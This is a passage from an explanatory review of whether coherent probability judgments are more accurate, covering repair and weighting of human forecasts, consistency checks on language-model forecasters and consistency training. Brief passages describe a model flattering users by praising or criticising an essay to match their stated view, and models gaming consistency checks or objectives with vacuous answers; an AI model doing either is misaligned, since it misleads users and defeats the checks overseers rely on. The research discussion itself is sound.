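Ben's numbers for Armstrong and Aldrin sum to 0.7, which is 0.3 less than his 1.0 for "either", so the repair moves each of the three numbers by 0.1 to reach the nearest coherent set. The distance between his original and repaired answers, ι, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which for Ben is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.173.

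A formula then turns each distance into a weight. The table uses w = e^(−βι) with β = 10. A larger β punishes incoherence more, and β = 0 gives everyone the same weight. Finally, the group's answer is the weighted average of the repaired answers y:

Σwy / Σw.

For Armstrong, the plain average of the original answers is 0.53. Repair raises it to 0.63, and weighting raises it to 0.84. With β = 100, Ben and Cal have almost no influence, so the average is 0.90, which is Ann's answer.

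Weighting can also make the average less accurate. If Ann had been equally sure that it was Aldrin, with answers of 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, she would have been just as coherent. Weighting with β = 10 would then have lowered the average of the repaired answers from 0.37 (unweighted) to 0.18.

Researchers have tried other formulas. One, ((max ι − ι) / max ι)^β, compares each person with the least coherent member of the group, who always gets a weight of zero. Another, (1/rank)^β, depends only on rank. With β = 1, Ann, Ben and Cal would have weights of 1, 1/2 and 0 under the comparison formula, and 1, 1/2 and 1/3 under the rank formula.

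### How much repair helps

In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues measured how much repair helps in practice, using forecasts from five groups of 17 to 47 people. Each person gave probabilities for 10 simple events and 24 combinations, such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The researchers repaired each person's answers separately. They also pooled each group's answers and repaired the pool, which averages people's opinions and removes contradictions at the same time.

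| Average Brier score | Original answers | Each person repaired | Plain group average | Group pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students on stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Students on the economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball fans, game 1 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball fans, game 2 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Homeowners on housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

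Repairing each person's answers to make them coherent lowered their Brier scores by 9% to 19%, but the business students and homeowners still scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. In four of the five groups, taking a plain average of everyone's answers helped more than repairing each person's answers. Doing both gave the best score in all five groups.

Predd and colleagues also calculated the average probability that people gave to events that happened, minus the average for events that didn't. Repairing each person's answers raised this difference in all five groups, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for the business students. The theorem doesn't cover this measure, so it didn't guarantee the improvement.

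Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, presented a method for pooling forecasts from experts who may be incoherent or skip questions. On real forecasts, its gains were competitive with those of rival methods. Mellers and Collins both cite this paper as an example of weighting, but Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009), in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*, describe weighting as their own addition to the repair method. The 2008 gains are therefore better evidence for pooling and repair than for weighting.

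### How much weighting adds

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tested weighting on a much larger scale. They used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. Weighted repair was significantly more accurate than unweighted repair. However, only one of the two kinds of weight they tried measured coherence, while the other measured how close people were to the consensus. All the questions also concerned a single election, so there were far fewer independent tests than estimates.

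*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) combined repair with weighting, and together they improved on a plain average by up to 30%. In the general-knowledge part of the research, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. On the moon landing, for example, the statements were that Armstrong was first, that he wasn't, that Aldrin was first, and that one of the two was.

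Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) studied repair and weighting in one experiment, reported in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*. They asked for some probabilities directly and obtained others from judgments of how likely one event was relative to another. Repair always improved accuracy. Weighting could improve it too, but how much depended on the weighting formula and on how they had asked for the probabilities.

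Collins and colleagues isolated the effect of weighting more carefully. They first repaired everyone's answers, then compared a weighted average of the repaired answers with their plain average, so any difference was due to weighting alone. They ran this comparison on data from six earlier experiments, including the two with Karvetski's 58 students. The other four, by Wu and colleagues, had 2,858 participants and concerned a fictional place called Turtle Island.

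Turtle Island has two species of turtle that look identical but differ in how often they carry certain genes. Some participants learned how common each species was and how common a gene was within each species. They then estimated how common the gene was overall, and how likely a turtle with the gene was to belong to a given species. Others learned the answers to those questions and estimated what the first group had been told. As an invented example, suppose 40% of turtles belong to species B, and the gene occurs in 50% of species B and 20% of the other species. Then 32% of all turtles have the gene (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2), and 62.5% of those belong to species B (0.20 / 0.32).

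Collins and colleagues simulated groups of up to 100 people by sampling from the real participants, 1,000 times for each experiment. They tried three weighting formulas with β at 1, 10 and 100, and measured error as the average distance between the group's probability and the true value. In the best case, weighting reduced this error by 21.4% on general knowledge and 38.0% on Turtle Island. Groups of about 10 people got most of the benefit.

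These are the best results from many combinations, so a user who had to choose a formula in advance should expect worse results. The simulated groups of 100 general-knowledge respondents also came from only 28 or 30 real students, with many repeats.

The error measure may overstate the benefit of weighting on general knowledge as well, because scoring by plain distance rewards exaggerated confidence. Heavy weighting often favored people who were both coherent and certain, so part of the 21.4% may reflect greater confidence rather than better knowledge.

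### Why coherent people might be more accurate

Collins and colleagues propose two explanations. In one, the *causal route*, people are accurate because they follow the laws of probability. Turtle Island works this way, since applying Bayes' rule to the information provided gives the right answer. The breast cancer problem works the same way, which is another reason the superforecasters' results may not tell us much about forecasting real events.

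On the *diagnostic route*, coherence is a sign that someone knows the answer. A person who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give Armstrong a probability of 1, Aldrin 0, and "either" 1. These answers are coherent even if the person has never thought about the laws of probability, because the truth is always coherent. People who don't know the answer have to guess, and their guesses may be incoherent.

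The two routes can operate together. Forecasting an election, for example, requires both knowledge of the candidates and the ability to combine probabilities correctly.

### Asking related questions side by side

The two general-knowledge experiments differed in the order of the questions. In one, students judged all the statements on a topic in a row. In the other, they judged one statement on each of the 60 topics before returning to the first topic. Staying coherent is much harder when related questions are so far apart, yet weighting worked better in that experiment. With groups of two people, weighting beat the plain average in more than 82% of simulations, compared with more than 59% when related questions were together.

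The diagnostic route explains why. Someone who sees the statements together can give coherent probabilities without knowing anything about the moon landing. When the statements are far apart, people who know the answer still give coherent probabilities, but people who are guessing tend to forget their earlier answers and contradict them.

Suppose 30% of people know the answer and are always coherent. If 60% of the others are coherent when the questions are together, a coherent person has a 42% chance of knowing the answer (0.30 / 0.72). If spreading out the questions reduces that 60% to 20%, the chance rises to 68% (0.30 / 0.44).

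This creates a conflict between improving people's coherence and using it to identify experts. Collins and colleagues recommend making the logical connections as clear as possible when accuracy depends on applying probability laws, which should make people both more coherent and more accurate. When the aim is to find people who know the facts, they suggest keeping related questions apart and repairing the answers afterward. Researchers can do the same with a language model by asking each question in a separate conversation.

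### When heavy weighting costs accuracy

Heavy weighting makes the group's answer depend on a few people, which is risky if some of them are coherent for the wrong reasons. On Turtle Island, four participants answered 50% to everything, which counted as perfectly coherent but was wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. Among participants who worked forward from the species' frequencies, increasing the group from 25 to 100 people made the most heavily weighted averages slightly worse, because larger groups were more likely to include one of these four. The weighted averages were still more accurate than the plain average.

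Moderate weighting reduces this risk, and so does choosing better constraints. People often say 50% when they mean they have no idea. Someone who answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite must sum to 1, but breaks the rule that the probability of "either Armstrong or Aldrin" must equal the sum of the probabilities for each man. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left the rule about opposites out of the weighting.

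Coherence constraints can't identify people who are certain of the wrong answer and consistent about it, whichever constraints are chosen. On general knowledge questions, increasing β improved accuracy on average, but the weighted average beat the plain average slightly less often. People who were certain and coherent were usually right, but their errors were large when they were wrong.

### Does coherence on one task predict accuracy on another?

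Coherence doesn't seem to be a general sign of good judgment, so an organization couldn't rely on testing people once and then trusting the most coherent ones on other questions. Collins and colleagues weighted people's answers on each general-knowledge topic by their coherence on the other 59. The gains were small and inconsistent when related questions were spread out, and almost zero when they were together. Knowing who first walked on the moon makes someone coherent about the moon landing, but it doesn't help with an unrelated topic.

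The results were better on Turtle Island, where they weighted people's estimates of how common things were by the coherence of their conditional estimates. These included the chance that a turtle with a certain gene belongs to a certain species, and the chance that a turtle of that species has the gene. This weighting usually beat a plain average, though it helped less than weighting each kind of estimate by its own coherence. The two tasks were closely related, and someone who can apply Bayes' rule to one can probably apply it to the other. Fan and colleagues likewise found that weighting helped more on the questions they had used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

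## Are more coherent AI forecasts more accurate, and does repairing them help?

Language models that contradict themselves less tend to make more accurate forecasts. But repairing a model's contradictions hasn't reliably improved its forecasts, and some repairs have made them worse. Contradictions are more useful as a warning, because a model's answers are usually less accurate when they conflict.

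### Testing forecasts before the outcome

A forecast about 2035 normally can't be scored until 2035. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing related forecasts against each other instead. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks this rule has made at least one bad forecast, although the check can't show which one.

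The researchers first tried the idea on chess engines, which play too well for people to judge their individual moves. In one position, the engine Leela Chess Zero gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played that move, the estimate fell to 0%. Such failures were rare. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, so Leela's evaluation should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in only 0.09% of 200,000 positions.

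Language models gave inconsistent probabilities much more often. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability that certain events would happen and, separately, that they would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points on 53% of the pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 11% for GPT-4. On a harder test, based on Bayes' rule, GPT-4 did only slightly better, with strong violations on 59% of the items compared with 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

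Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. Violations of Bayes' rule did not change significantly. They call this slight evidence that making a model pass one check doesn't make it more coherent in general.

### Ten checks and a common unit

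In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) expanded the list to ten checks. They measured every violation as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

If the model's probabilities were fixed prices, the trader could repeat a Dutch book forever, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. Moving the price of an event from x to y earns the trader ln(y/x) if the event happens. For a model that gives A a probability of p and not-A a probability of q, the largest guaranteed profit is

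−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for not-A allow a profit of 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a violation. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but those probabilities allow a profit of about 0.057. A probability of 0.01 for not-A implies a 99% chance of A rather than 89%, so the two answers differ elevenfold on how likely A is to be false.

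Paleka and colleagues compared these violations with Brier scores on two sets of questions with known outcomes. One set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news | Does 50% for everything pass? |
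|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is possible given P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
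| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional check was the best predictor of accuracy. Negation, the simplest check, was unreliable. On the news questions, forecasters whose probabilities for an event happening and not happening summed closer to 100% were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

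The last column may help explain the difference. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. The formulas imply that it also passes four others. The three checks it fails correlated best with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because passing them requires distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

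These correlations rest on at most 15 forecasters, built from eight models available in 2024. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam for language models, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did, although the conditional check predicted it considerably better.

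### An attempt at repair

The trader's best bets can also repair the forecasts, because they move the prices to a coherent set. If a model gives a question a probability of 0.7 and a reworded version of it 0.4, the trader gets the largest guaranteed profit by moving both prices to 0.555.

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that applies this repair. For each question, it generates one or more related questions, asks the original model for probabilities on all of them, and repairs the whole set. It then returns only the repaired answer to the original question.

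Repaired forecasts can still be incoherent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system repairs the first answer using the second, which gives about 0.55, and repairs the second using the third, which gives about 0.65, so the two repaired answers still disagree. Repeating the repair can bring them closer together, but the cost grows quickly. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap model gpt-4o-mini, so they tested only three of the checks.

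The table gives the results on the news questions after four rounds of repair. The middle columns show average guaranteed profit, so lower is better throughout.

| Repair used | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
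| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of the check it targeted. The negation repair nearly eliminated contradictions between forecasts on opposite questions, but violations of the conditional check more than doubled and the forecasts became less accurate. Their Brier score had already worsened to 0.204 after one round. Paraphrase and expected evidence repairs improved the score slightly. Paleka and colleagues conclude that repair didn't reliably improve accuracy or performance on checks it hadn't targeted. They also warn that a model trained to pass such checks could learn to do so without forecasting any better.

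The two repairs that improved the Brier score were also the two that reduced violations across all ten checks. With only four repairs, that may be a coincidence, but it suggests that results on checks a repair did not target could show whether it has helped.

### Why didn't the theorem guarantee an improvement?

The dominance theorem guarantees that the right repair improves the total score on a set of questions. The results were probably disappointing because Paleka and colleagues scored only one question from each set, though this is an inference that the experiment didn't test. A repair can make one answer worse while improving the total, and here the system may have kept the worse answer and discarded the improved ones. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because ArbitrageForecaster's repair was designed for the logarithmic score, while the results are Brier scores.

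Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, use an identity that shows when averaging two answers to the same question helps. If the answers are p and p′, their average is m, and the correct probability is q, then

((p − q)² + (p′ − q)²) / 2 = (p − p′)² / 4 + (m − q)².

The left side is the expected squared error from picking one of the two answers at random. Averaging them always gives a smaller error than that unless they are equal, but one of the answers alone can be more accurate than the average. If the correct probability is 0.30 and the answers are 0.32 and 0.60, the average is 0.46. Its squared error is 0.026, compared with 0.045 for a random choice and 0.0004 for the first answer.

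For someone who cares about only one question, then, repair helps only if the answers to the added questions are good enough. A language model wrote ArbitrageForecaster's added questions, and to do so it had to negate or combine long descriptions of what would count as a yes. The forecasting model may sometimes have answered these questions less well than the originals.

### Betting against fifteen models

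A model's forecasts can pass each check separately even when no single probability distribution fits them all. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore tested whole sets of forecasts at once. They gave models a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 days and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, from a large fall to a large rise. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "any rise" or "anything except a large fall". The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session, with no access to their other answers.

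A linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice under linear limits, then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit for a total stake of $1. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The first two probabilities add up to 78.33%, so a trader who buys the two separate bets and sells the combined one, with a third of a dollar on each, makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. This profit also measures how much repair the forecasts need. Here, changing each forecast by at most 1.1 percentage points is enough to make them coherent.

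Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, almost 100 times as much. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked very similarly on the two measures, with a correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their incoherence, but only 32 by their accuracy.

Incoherence probably accounts for only part of the difference in accuracy. Making the worst model's forecasts coherent required moving some probability by about 0.2 on average. By the theorem, the nearest coherent repair would improve the total Brier score for the 14 events by at least 0.2², or 0.04, which is about 0.003 per forecast. The actual improvement could be larger, but this guaranteed minimum is much smaller than the 0.019 gap between the most and least accurate models.

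General ability could explain much of the correlation here too. Some of the models may also have been trained on the outcomes, because their knowledge extends past the test dates. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. The range of Brier scores may be narrow because even an excellent forecaster can predict little about one day's stock return.

### Asking all the questions at once

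Andrews and Sarkar then changed how they asked GPT-OSS-120B for its forecasts. Including an event and its opposite in the same request reduced incoherence. When they included all 14 events in one request, the incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce, which is almost none.

This could mean that thinking about all the events together gave the model a better picture of what might happen. But the model could also have picked probabilities for the four ranges and added them to get the other ten, which would make all 14 coherent even if the four were no better than before.

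The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Andrews and Sarkar compared how coherent the answers were under each way of asking, but not how accurate they were. Researchers could test this by asking the questions separately, repairing the answers, and comparing their Brier score with that of answers given together. If the answers given together scored no better, the model would probably have done little more than the arithmetic.

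The result doesn't show that a model's forecasts are trustworthy when it gives them all at once. When forecasters can see their other answers, as the students who judged related statements side by side could, coherence is weaker evidence of what they know.

Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions made it less coherent, but giving it the proportions directly made it more coherent. Some irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, increased incoherence about tenfold. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because all five were identical 95% of the time.

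### When a contradiction is a warning

To find out whether contradictions reveal errors on particular questions, researchers need to know the correct probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on problems where they can be calculated exactly. In one, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model has to judge one newspaper from its track record. The correct chance that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. If it is careful, the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing, and if it is careless, a 37.4% chance. Overall, the chance of closure is

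0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each model for the overall chance directly and for each of the other numbers in separate conversations, then used those other numbers to calculate a second overall chance. The gap between the two is measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where a gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points.

The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than 2 percentage points for each. It was 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. All seven models nearly always passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. This kind of check, which GPT-3.5-turbo failed half the time, therefore revealed almost nothing about these models.

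A gap can come from unstable answers or from a lasting conflict between the model's judgments. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to tell these apart. A gap that moves randomly around zero as the wording changes is noise, and averaging several answers will reduce it. Asking again won't remove a gap that stays at about the same value. To estimate the size of the lasting part, Potash averaged each problem's gap over the three wordings, squared that average, and took the mean across problems. Potash then subtracted a third of the variance between wordings, to remove the noise left in a three-answer average, and took the square root. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26, but the lasting part was 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.11 for GLM, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

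Within every model, problems with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the two answers were more than 0.5 apart, the error in the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the two were within 0.1. Some of this is unavoidable, because if two answers are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth.

But many errors occur without the warning. GPT-6.1 Sol had gaps above 0.5 on only 2 of 130 tests. On the 94 tests where its answers nearly agreed, it was still wrong by 0.25 on average, or about 6 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error comes from problems that describe probabilities in words such as "usually", which the model has to turn into numbers.

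Chen and Li show how two answers can be wrong in the same direction. They asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, about an event whose correct probability was 69%. Its answer was 84% when they asked about the event directly and 97% when they listed the event and its opposite as two options. Because the answers are 13 points apart, their average error had to be at least 6.5 points, but it was actually 21 points because both answers were too high. Across four systems, disagreement of this kind accounted for only 11% to 52% of the average error.

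Shared errors can also make the less accurate of two systems look better when they are compared by how closely each one's answers agree. Jev's two answers differed by 19 points on average, compared with 6 for Kev, a similar model with published weights. But Jev's average error was 19 points and Kev's was 29.

Other warning signs, such as low confidence, may work better than inconsistency. Chen and Li tried answering only the half of the questions on which a system's two answers were closest. Jev was the only system for which this led to better decisions than answering the half on which it was most confident.

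### Which of two conflicting answers is worse?

Potash's results also show why no single method of repair works for every model. The table covers problems where the direct answer and the answer calculated from pieces were more than 0.5 apart. It leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had too few such problems to compare.

| Model | Average error, direct answer | Average error, calculated answer | How often the calculated answer was closer |
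|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

Replacing the direct answer with the calculated one would have helped Gemini and hurt Haiku. Across all problems, including those where the answers agreed, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the direct answer was higher than the calculated one on some problems and lower on others.

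Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found an even sharper difference between Jev and Laya, a small open model. Both models sorted customer requests into 150 specific types, grouped into 10 broad categories. Joy asked for the specific type directly, then recalculated its probability by multiplying the category's probability by the type's probability within that category. This makes the broad and specific answers agree, but it discards the direct answer. A repair to the nearest coherent set of probabilities would normally change both the broad and specific answers.

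Rebuilding the probabilities lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% and raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. The changes were in the same directions but smaller on two other collections of questions and requests.

Jev did worse because it was bad at the added question, which asked for the request's broad category. It identified the specific type of request 91% of the time but the category only 68% of the time, even though the type determines the category. When a customer asked for help paying an electricity bill, Jev correctly gave "pay bill" a probability of 1. For the category, however, it favored "utility" and gave "banking", where the dataset puts bill payments, a probability of zero. This made the rebuilt probability of "pay bill" zero too, and the final answer was "calculator".

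Laya had the opposite strengths. It identified the broad category 40% of the time and the specific type only 23% of the time, so using the broad category helped. A developer could find out which method suits each model by testing both on requests with known answers.

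## Does training a model to agree with itself make it more truthful?

Training a model to agree with itself can make it much more accurate when its most common answers are already right. When they are wrong, the same training makes the model repeat the mistake more consistently. In long runs with no outside check, accuracy has often risen at first and then collapsed.

Training changes the model itself, whereas the repairs described so far changed only its answers. Any benefit or harm from training could therefore extend to questions that nobody checked.

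### The case for consistency training

Most training scores each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this misses failures that show up only when someone compares answers. For example, a model might praise an essay when the user claims to like it and criticize the same essay when the user claims to dislike it. Either review could look reasonable alone, but the pair shows that the model is telling users what they want to hear.

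Pres and colleagues propose a general objective for such cases. A function φ looks at a set of related questions x₁, …, xₙ and the model's answers y₁, …, yₙ. It returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training tries to raise its average value,

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)].

They describe three ways to combine this with an ordinary training objective. A *hard* constraint allows only fully consistent models. A *soft* constraint adds λ times the consistency score to the ordinary objective, so a larger λ puts more weight on consistency. *Projection* finds the closest set of answer probabilities that satisfies the constraint and trains the model toward it, much like a coherent repair built into the model.

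Training a model to agree with itself is appealing because it can use questions that have no answer key. It might also correct the model's weaker answers by making them consistent with its more reliable answers to related questions.

Pres and colleagues, who advocate consistency training, warn that a model could satisfy φ with useless answers, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. The forecaster who answers 50% to every question is another example. They recommend combining consistency training with objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or penalizing the model for drifting far from its original behavior.

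*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) suggests taking the penalties from theorems about rational behavior. For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed betting profit that Andrews and Sarkar used to compare fifteen models. If that profit is zero, the same answers would pass any other test of coherence.

A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat allows a similar penalty for inconsistent choices. Suppose a model has $10 a week to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When the prices swap, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each week it could have bought the other week's basket for $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. The $2 difference is 20% of the budget, so the penalty is 0.2.

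Andrews stresses that a model could pass all these tests with terrible beliefs and goals. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made the forecasts more coherent, even though it wasn't trained for coherence. That shows accuracy leading to coherence, whereas consistency training depends on the reverse.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a more ambitious system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of pursuing goals of its own. Its training objective would penalize inconsistent probabilities.

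### What earlier systems borrowed from outside

Researchers first tried to improve models' factual beliefs by correcting inconsistent answers without retraining. BeliefBank (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a language model's yes-or-no answers about plants and animals, and a solver changed the answers that clashed most with the rest. Both consistency and accuracy improved. The researchers supplied the rules connecting the answers, for instance that a dog is a mammal, so some of the added accuracy came from those facts.

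ConCoRD (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced the supplied rules with a second model that predicts whether two statements conflict. In one example, the question-answering model answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. A solver chose the set of answers that best balanced the model's confidence in each answer against the conflicts between them. This raised one visual question-answering model's accuracy by 5 percentage points. The outside help came from the second model's training on examples of entailment and contradiction that people had labeled.

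In deductive closure training (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024), a model started from a few statements, wrote others that followed from them or contradicted them, and estimated how likely each was to be true. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the most probable consistent set. When the starting statements came from a trusted source, accuracy improved by 3% to 26%, depending on the test. When the model wrote the starting statements too, accuracy on a fact-checking test improved by 12%. This is the best early evidence that consistency training can help without outside facts, though it comes from a single test.

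### Using consistency to find what a model knows

A model's answers may differ from what it has learned, for example because it is imitating a mistaken writer. *Contrast-consistent search*, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), looks for the truth in the model's internal activity instead. The researchers write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the internal activity into a probability. If it gives the two versions probabilities of p⁺ and p⁻, training minimizes

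(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out answering 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers, even though they were trained without being shown the correct answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, objected that many things other than truth satisfy this formula. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana". A probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 whenever the word appears and 0 whenever it doesn't, and do the opposite for "no". It would get a perfect score while detecting only the word. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can do the same with any yes-or-no property of the questions. In their experiments, probes often learned to detect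 an added word or a character's stated opinion instead of the right answer.

*Internal coherence maximization* requires more agreement. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can each easily predict from the others, then fine-tune the model on them. On tests of math solutions and common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The method can only find distinctions that are already natural to the model. It did no better than guessing when the intended labels reflected an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun.

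The objection to probes applies here too, though less strongly, because popular misconceptions could also be easy to predict from one another. In these experiments, the labels that fitted together best were mostly correct, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

### Rewarding the most common answer

The most widely studied form of consistency training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more probable. For math problems, the reward normally comes from an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote:

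1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Each solution that reached this answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
4. Training on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more probable.

The updated model then votes again, so the most common answer can change during training.

On AIME 2024, a set of problems from a US high school competition, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on the test problems without seeing the answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 4.6% to 10.0%.

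The Qwen result may exaggerate what voting can do. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn that this model had probably seen some of the tests before. Given the first 60% of problems from MATH-500, another popular math test, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In another study they review, random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

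Voting can still improve accuracy. Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 70 of them, the right answer is its most common one, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 30, a wrong answer is most common, and the model gives the right one 10% of the time. A single attempt is right 38% of the time. If training made the model always give its most common answer, overall accuracy would rise to 70%, but accuracy on the other 30 problems would fall from 10% to zero. The model's answers would also stop varying, so users would lose a warning that something was wrong.

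### Wrong labels, correct rewards

Majority voting can give mostly correct rewards even when it usually picks the wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training in Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the majority answer was correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

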